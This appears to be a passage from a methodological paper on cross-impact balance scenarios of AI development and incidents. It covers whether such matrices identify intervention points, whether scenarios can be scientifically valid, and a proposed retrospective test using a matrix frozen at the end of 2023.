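The illustrative matrix can show why the test should include interventions. Suppose a real system followed its scores exactly and settled according to the rules of CIB. Which single factor, other than incidents themselves, could a government fix to rule out every scenario with many incidents?

| Factor fixed | Group by active and passive sums | Rules out high incidents? |
|---|---|---|
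| Capability, low | driver | yes |
| Competitive pressure, low | driver | yes |
| Dependence, low | dependent | yes |
| Binding rules, strict | driver | no |

The list of drivers includes one factor that fails and omits one that works, even though every score is correct. This comparison can test the sums but not CIB, because the imagined system already follows CIB's rules. A fair test of CIB would need a system that works differently, such as a system dynamics model with stocks and delays.

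Researchers disagree about a closely related problem, whether the connections in a causal diagram show where to intervene. McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying a Systems Map*, measured how central each factor was in a diagram of childhood obesity that groups had drawn together. Known drivers of obesity came out as the most central. This may not validate the method, because people who draw such a diagram may well know the main drivers already and give them more arrows. Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, argue that this kind of analysis leads to false inferences about where to intervene. The illustrative example supports their warning, since a factor's connections don't show whether changing it would move the system to another stable state.

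Comparing two ways of ranking on random matrices, as Tripathi and colleagues did, can't settle this dispute, because agreement between the rankings is no evidence that either one predicts how a system behaves.

### Can scenarios be scientifically valid?

*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* cites R. A. Rosen's 2025 article, *Problems with creating useful scientifically valid futures scenarios*, to support the point that policymakers often need more than a single central path or a single band of outcomes. A band shows how far outcomes might vary, but not whether the variation comes from a temporary shock, a different set of influences or ignorance about the system.

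Rosen's doubt about validity applies to cross-impact scenarios because they are hard to refute. The illustrative matrix yields one scenario with everything high and one with everything low. If the world in 2031 has high capability and few incidents, a defender of the matrix can say that the system hasn't settled yet. If incidents then rise, the defender can claim success. A panel can prevent this only by stating beforehand how long a mixed state may last before it counts against the matrix.

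Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*, give two further reasons for doubt. They write mainly about mathematical models that use a lot of data, but both reasons also apply to a matrix. First, a model represents what people already know, so it leaves out the unknowns that surprises come from. Second, most models need the world to stay stable, but people use them to justify policies that change it. Their example is the coronavirus pandemic, when scenarios of rapid spread helped to justify strict quarantines, which then prevented those scenarios from coming true. Similarly, a warning about AI incidents might lead to rules that prevent them, and anyone who simply compared the warning with events would count it as a mistake.

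The usual reply is that scenarios should be judged by whether they help people decide. A contributor to a discussion by Abdullah, Tang and colleagues doesn't think scenarios have to be scientifically true, and calls them provocations to think about different questions. Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues likewise ask authors for "relevance over precision". This view has some merit, because a panel that argues about whether incidents strengthen or weaken support for regulation may discover a question its government needs to investigate, whatever score the panel enters.

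But whether a method is useful is also a factual question, and participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that it is. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, say evidence that foresight tools work is urgently needed, and use scenario planning to show what experiments could contribute. Earlier evaluations, including Steven Alter's 1979 evaluation of generic cross-impact models, didn't settle the question. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, used cross-impact analysis to compare responses to a hypothetical crisis, so there was no real outcome to check. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, offer a framework of quality criteria drawn from the literature. Such criteria can catch careless work, but a scenario could meet all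 of them without improving decisions.

An experiment could test whether the benefit of a matrix comes from the experts' scores or from the discussion. The organisers would randomly assign teams of officials to plan for AI incidents with a panel's matrix, the same matrix with its scores shuffled, or a plain list of the factors. Judges who don't know which material each team had would rate the plans. If the shuffled matrix helped as much as the real one, the benefit would come from the discussion, and a government could hold the discussion without spending months on scoring.

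For some decisions, a matrix is useful only if it is correct. A scenario meant to provoke discussion can do so even if it is wrong, but if a legislature passes strict rules because the matrix has a minus sign for their effect on incidents, that sign needs to be right.

### A retrospective test for AI

*Evaluation designs for technology assessments and forecasts* (1977) distinguished evaluations planned in advance from those made afterwards, and evaluations of single studies from comparisons of several. Yet Koessler and Schuett found no empirical study of how accurate cross-impact analysis is. AI has changed so fast since 2023 that a three-year test would be informative.

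The organisers would freeze a matrix that uses only information available on 31 December 2023. Today's experts can't supply the scores without hindsight, because they know what happened next. Hindsight also rules out the illustrative matrix. The ratings that Kilian and colleagues collected in 2022 are free of hindsight, but they contain no directed influences. The organisers could extract scores from documents published before the cutoff, or generate them with a language model whose training data end in 2023, after checking that the model has no information about later events. One advantage of this test is that nobody acted on the frozen matrix, so its predictions can't have changed the outcome.

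For each influence, the frozen record would state a direction, a lag, a measure and a comparison. The table shows what this could look like if a panel in 2023 had given the illustrative scores:

| Influence | Comparison | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to dependence, +3 (1) | services that could use a much better AI system from 2024, and those that couldn't | reliance on AI grows faster in the first group by 2025 |
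| Competitive pressure to incidents, +1 (1) | developers who gained a close rival in 2024, and those who didn't | more incidents in the first group by 2025 |
| Incidents to rules, +3 (2) | countries with a serious incident in 2024, and similar countries without one | stricter rules in the first group by 2026 |
| Rules to competitive pressure, −2 (2) | markets where binding rules took effect in 2024, and other markets | more time between releases in the first group by 2026 |

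Comparisons between groups are necessary because trends alone prove little. If capability, dependence and incidents all rose after 2023, a matrix full of plus signs would look accurate even if none of the influences existed. Comparisons don't rule out every other explanation. For example, countries with serious incidents may also have more active regulators, so the groups should be as similar as possible before the influence begins.

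A simple baseline helps avoid the same mistake. It could predict that every factor keeps changing at its rate from 2022 to 2023, with no difference between the groups. Only the predictions on which the matrix and the baseline disagree can show whether the matrix predicts better. Suppose there are ten such predictions, all independent, and either the matrix or the baseline is right each time. If the matrix were no better than a coin toss, it would still be right on at least eight of them 5.5 per cent of the time, and on at least nine 1.1 per cent of the time. Predictions about one country or one company are not independent, so the organisers would need more than ten. For the lags, they could report the average difference in months between the expected and observed dates, and list separately the effects that haven't appeared yet.

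The organisers also have to define the outcomes before looking at them. If "stricter rules" means laws passed, both Illinois and the European Union count. If it means duties in force, the Illinois audits and the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems don't count yet. Two coders who don't know what the matrix predicted should classify such cases separately, and the organisers can report the coders' agreement as kappa.

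By the end of 2026, the test would cover some influences much better than others. Four of the 17 illustrative influences take three years to have an effect, so the test could only capture the effects of changes that had happened by the end of 2023. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 came too late to test a two-year lag from incidents to rules. The balancing loop from incidents to rules and back takes five years, so even a perfect score on the separate influences wouldn't show that the loop works. To test the loop, a panel could freeze a second matrix now, predict stricter rules by 2028, and check in 2031 whether incidents have fallen more in countries that adopted such rules than in others.
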